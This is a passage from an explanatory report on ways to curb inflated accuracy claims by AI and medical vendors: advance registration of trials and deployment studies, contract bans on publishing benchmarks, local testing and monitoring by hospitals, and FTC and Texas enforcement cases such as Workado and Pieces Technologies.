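Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

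Medical journals did not require registration for publication until several years after 2000, but this institute adopted it early. Unpublished trials are unlikely to explain the change, since researchers published 88% of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin looked for. The choice of outcome is a more likely explanation. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their outcome at the end, almost half of the 25 trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

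Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, because other things changed around the same time. Ordinary care for heart disease improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. They did rule out tougher comparators as an explanation, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

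Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the American register opened to the public. Registration can therefore hardly have shaped the researchers' original plans, though it could still have limited what they reported at the end.

The main outcomes also changed. Roughly 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones. It is usually easier to change such measures than to prevent deaths and heart attacks, but even without those trials, the share showing a benefit still falls from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

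Positive results became much rarer in the later heart trials. Registration is plausibly part of the reason, but nobody can say how much of the drop it explains. Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect nearly disappears in registered drug trials also suggests that registration helps, but it has a similar weakness. The heart trials are also not a direct test of sponsorship bias, because a public institute was the main funder of all of them. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, so company support evidently did not guarantee a positive result.

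Registration helps only when researchers comply with it. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of earlier surveys, found that 66% of 938 trials that began enrolling after 2005 were registered. Hopewell and colleagues note that many registered trials still have no public results.

#### Registering a study of a deployed system

Registering a test of an AI system requires a longer product description than registering a drug trial, because the model's name alone doesn't identify what was tested. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested AI systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. They ran the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, through three companies that host it, and it scored 26, 62 and 68 out of 100. The company behind the 26 rejected requests with more than four images, and some tasks needed 13. The company behind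 the 62 advertised very long answers but cut them off at an eighth of the advertised length. They ran the tasks only once per host, so the difference between 62 and 68 could be partly chance, but the 26 is clearly not.

A useful entry for, say, a customer-service assistant would therefore have to fix at least the following before the study begins:

- the product, the exact model version, the company hosting it, and settings such as the instructions, cut-offs and surrounding software
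- what the researchers will do if the vendor updates the model halfway through
- which staff and customers take part, where, and between which dates
- the comparator, and how the researchers decide who gets the assistant
- one main outcome, how they will measure it, and which weeks count
- where they will publish the result, and by when, even if it is disappointing

Registration dates are harder to make meaningful for AI than for drugs. A drug trial has no results until patients have taken the drug, but a vendor can run its model over last year's records in an afternoon and then register whichever study plan gives the best figure. The simplest protection is to count only cases that arise after the registration date.

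Hardly anyone registers a deployment study in this way. Even in medicine, where journals require registration for randomised trials, most publications on AI have no registration number. Outside medicine, a company can post a plan on a public site such as the Open Science Framework but has little reason to because its customers do not ask for one.

### The right to test and publish

Hidden tests and registration don't help if the contract forbids customers to report what they find. Oracle's database licences have barred customers from publishing performance tests since the 1980s, after the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering results. Programmers still call these terms DeWitt clauses. The licence that the AI start-up offered the law school had a broad version of this clause, banning any "test or review".

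Stenstrom and colleagues ran into one of these clauses. They name the hosts that produced the 26 and the 62 but not the one that produced the 68, the best of the three results, because its public terms prohibit benchmarking. They acknowledge that outsiders therefore cannot repeat that run.

The researchers checked the public terms of every other company whose service they used and found no explicit ban on publishing this kind of comparison, so such bans are far from universal. Large customers often sign private contracts, which may be stricter. Cost was not an obstacle, since running the published evaluation of eleven systems took $245.99 in computing charges.

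The study was written by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, so it has its own conflict of interest. They left the company's products out of the ranking, but they had built the tasks as an internal test for those products. They kept the tasks secret and concede that readers therefore cannot check the results. A right to publish covers a vendor's competitors as well as its customers, and competitors' figures call for as much caution as anyone else's.

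#### A ban on gag clauses in health records

American law already limits these clauses for electronic health records. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 makes it a condition of federal certification that companies selling this software let customers discuss certain subjects, including its usability, its security and users' experiences with it. The list does not mention predictive accuracy, but a hospital's test of a sepsis alarm would probably count as a user's experience.

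It is hard to tell how much the rule has achieved. The University of Michigan published its damaging test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, but it might have done so without the law. The rule does not cover hiring tools, call-centre assistants or most other AI products. Before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale, buyers of those products have to negotiate the right to test them and publish the results.

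#### Testing locally and monitoring afterwards

A customer gains little from the right to test a system if it never does so. A hospital can run a new system on its own past records, or silently alongside normal work, before anyone acts on the output. These tests correct for a change of setting and an unrepresentative choice of cases, because they measure performance on the hospital's own patients, and they do not rely on the vendor's honesty.

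After the system goes live, the hospital has to keep checking it, because the patients and the software both change. Detecting a smaller drop in performance requires reviewing more cases. Suppose the software should find 90% of fractures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital has to review about 70 confirmed fractures. To detect a fall to 85%, it has to review about 250. If one patient in 25 has a fracture, 70 fractures means about 1,750 patients, which a large hospital sees quickly. If one in 500 has a fracture, the same check takes about 35,000 patients.

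A hospital that runs such a check every month has a 46% chance of at least one false warning in a year, even if the software never gets worse. Staff see the system's false alarms directly but see its misses only if someone looks for them, so a system that misses more cases each month can seem to be improving. For hosted models, an easy extra safeguard is to keep a few hundred local cases with known answers and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the version.

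Local testing can help a hospital stop a bad system early, but it does little to correct the public record unless hospitals publish the results. A vendor can keep quoting its original figure to the next customer.

### Penalties for false figures

#### Workado's 98%

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing that found the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

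The gap seems to be an extreme case of a model being used on unfamiliar data. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the developers had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers submitted marketing text. The advertised figure covered all types of text.

The coin-toss comparison may be too harsh. The announcement describes the 53% as accuracy on general-purpose text, but the legal analysis describes it as the share of non-academic AI-written text that the model classified correctly. If the legal analysis is right, the figure is a sensitivity, and the tool's overall accuracy also depends on how often it wrongly flagged human writing. A tool that caught 53% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 5% of human ones would be right 74% of the time on an even mix, which is still far below 98%.

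The FTC later approved the final order by three votes to none. *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, gives the date as 28 August 2025. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The FTC's analysis of the proposed order also lists a requirement that Workado describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. If every vendor had to do this, buyers could quickly see whether a figure came from a trial, came from a user survey or had no evidence behind it.

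The published terms include no fine. Workado risks a penalty, of up to $53,088 per violation, only if it breaches the final order. This is a weak deterrent because, on the arithmetic in the previous section, a vendor with a one in ten chance of being caught can expect to profit from exaggeration unless the penalty is more than ten times the gain. The law firm Crowell & Moring adds in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

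#### One error in 100,000

Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies in September 2024. The Dallas company's software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces had advertised very low rates of hallucination, meaning things the AI made up. It put "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000. (The two figures are the same number written in different ways.)

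Texas's attorney general alleged that Pieces Technologies' metrics were "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied wrongdoing and complained that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. It paid no penalty but agreed to explain more clearly how it describes its products' performance and how the products could cause harm. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Section 17.58*, failing to comply with such an agreement counts as evidence of a violation unless the company can rebut it.

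Fierce Healthcare's account includes no error rate measured by the state, which makes this case harder to judge than Workado's. A rate that low is very hard to establish. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. At five minutes each, that would take one person 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of work. Pieces had produced 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check, and automation might have sped it up. But a buyer who sees a claim like this should ask how many summaries a person read.

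#### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has since narrowed its approach to AI but has not given up cases of this kind. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a lawyer's summary for businesses, DiResta (2026) describes how the White House told the agency in July 2025 to review past orders and undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, on the grounds that potential misuse did not make the tool illegal. The Workado order stands, and DiResta presents it as an example of the current policy of pursuing false or unsupported claims about what an AI product can do.

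The large payments have come from cruder cases. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. They had advertised an AI service that supposedly chose advertisements by listening to people's conversations, but according to the FTC they were reselling email lists. A proposed order against Air AI, which sold business opportunities with unsupported promises about earnings and performance, includes an $18 million judgment. Of the cases DiResta describes, only Workado's concerned a measured accuracy figure, and it involved no payment.

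In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' answers away from accuracy for undisclosed reasons. It would treat a company as potentially deceptive if it misrepresented how often its system gives wrong answers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government would become the judge of what is true. That objection is strongest for political or contested answers and much weaker for an advertised error rate, which anyone can check by counting wrong answers.

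Penalties work best alongside the other remedies, because a regulator needs an independent figure to compare with the vendor's. In December 2024, the FTC used NIST's test results in its complaint against IntelliVision, which had claimed that its face-recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. No such test exists for claims about hours saved. When a flattering figure is accurate but incomplete, a regulator has to show that it was misleading or had no adequate support, which is much harder than showing that a number is wrong.

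| Remedy | Bias it blocks | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test on hidden data | Easy cases, weak comparators, convenient definitions of a correct answer | NIST and Project AIR have published unflattering results under vendors' names | Vendors can stay away or send a version they do not sell |
| Advance registration | Choosing the outcome or the weeks after seeing the results | Positive heart trials fell from 57% to 8% in the count by Kaplan and Irvin, but other things changed too | Vendors can test on old records first, and few have to register |
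| Right to test and publish | Suppression of bad results | Outside tests exposed the first version of Epic's sepsis model, though perhaps not because of any law | Few customers have the time or staff to test |
| Local testing and monitoring | Figures from unrepresentative patients or old versions | No controlled evidence, but about 70 known cases can reveal a 10-point drop | Slow to detect small drops, and misses are hard to see |
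| Penalties for false claims | Invented or unsupported figures | Workado had to stop making its claim, but nobody has measured the effect on other vendors | Selective but true figures usually escape, and a first offence may cost nothing |
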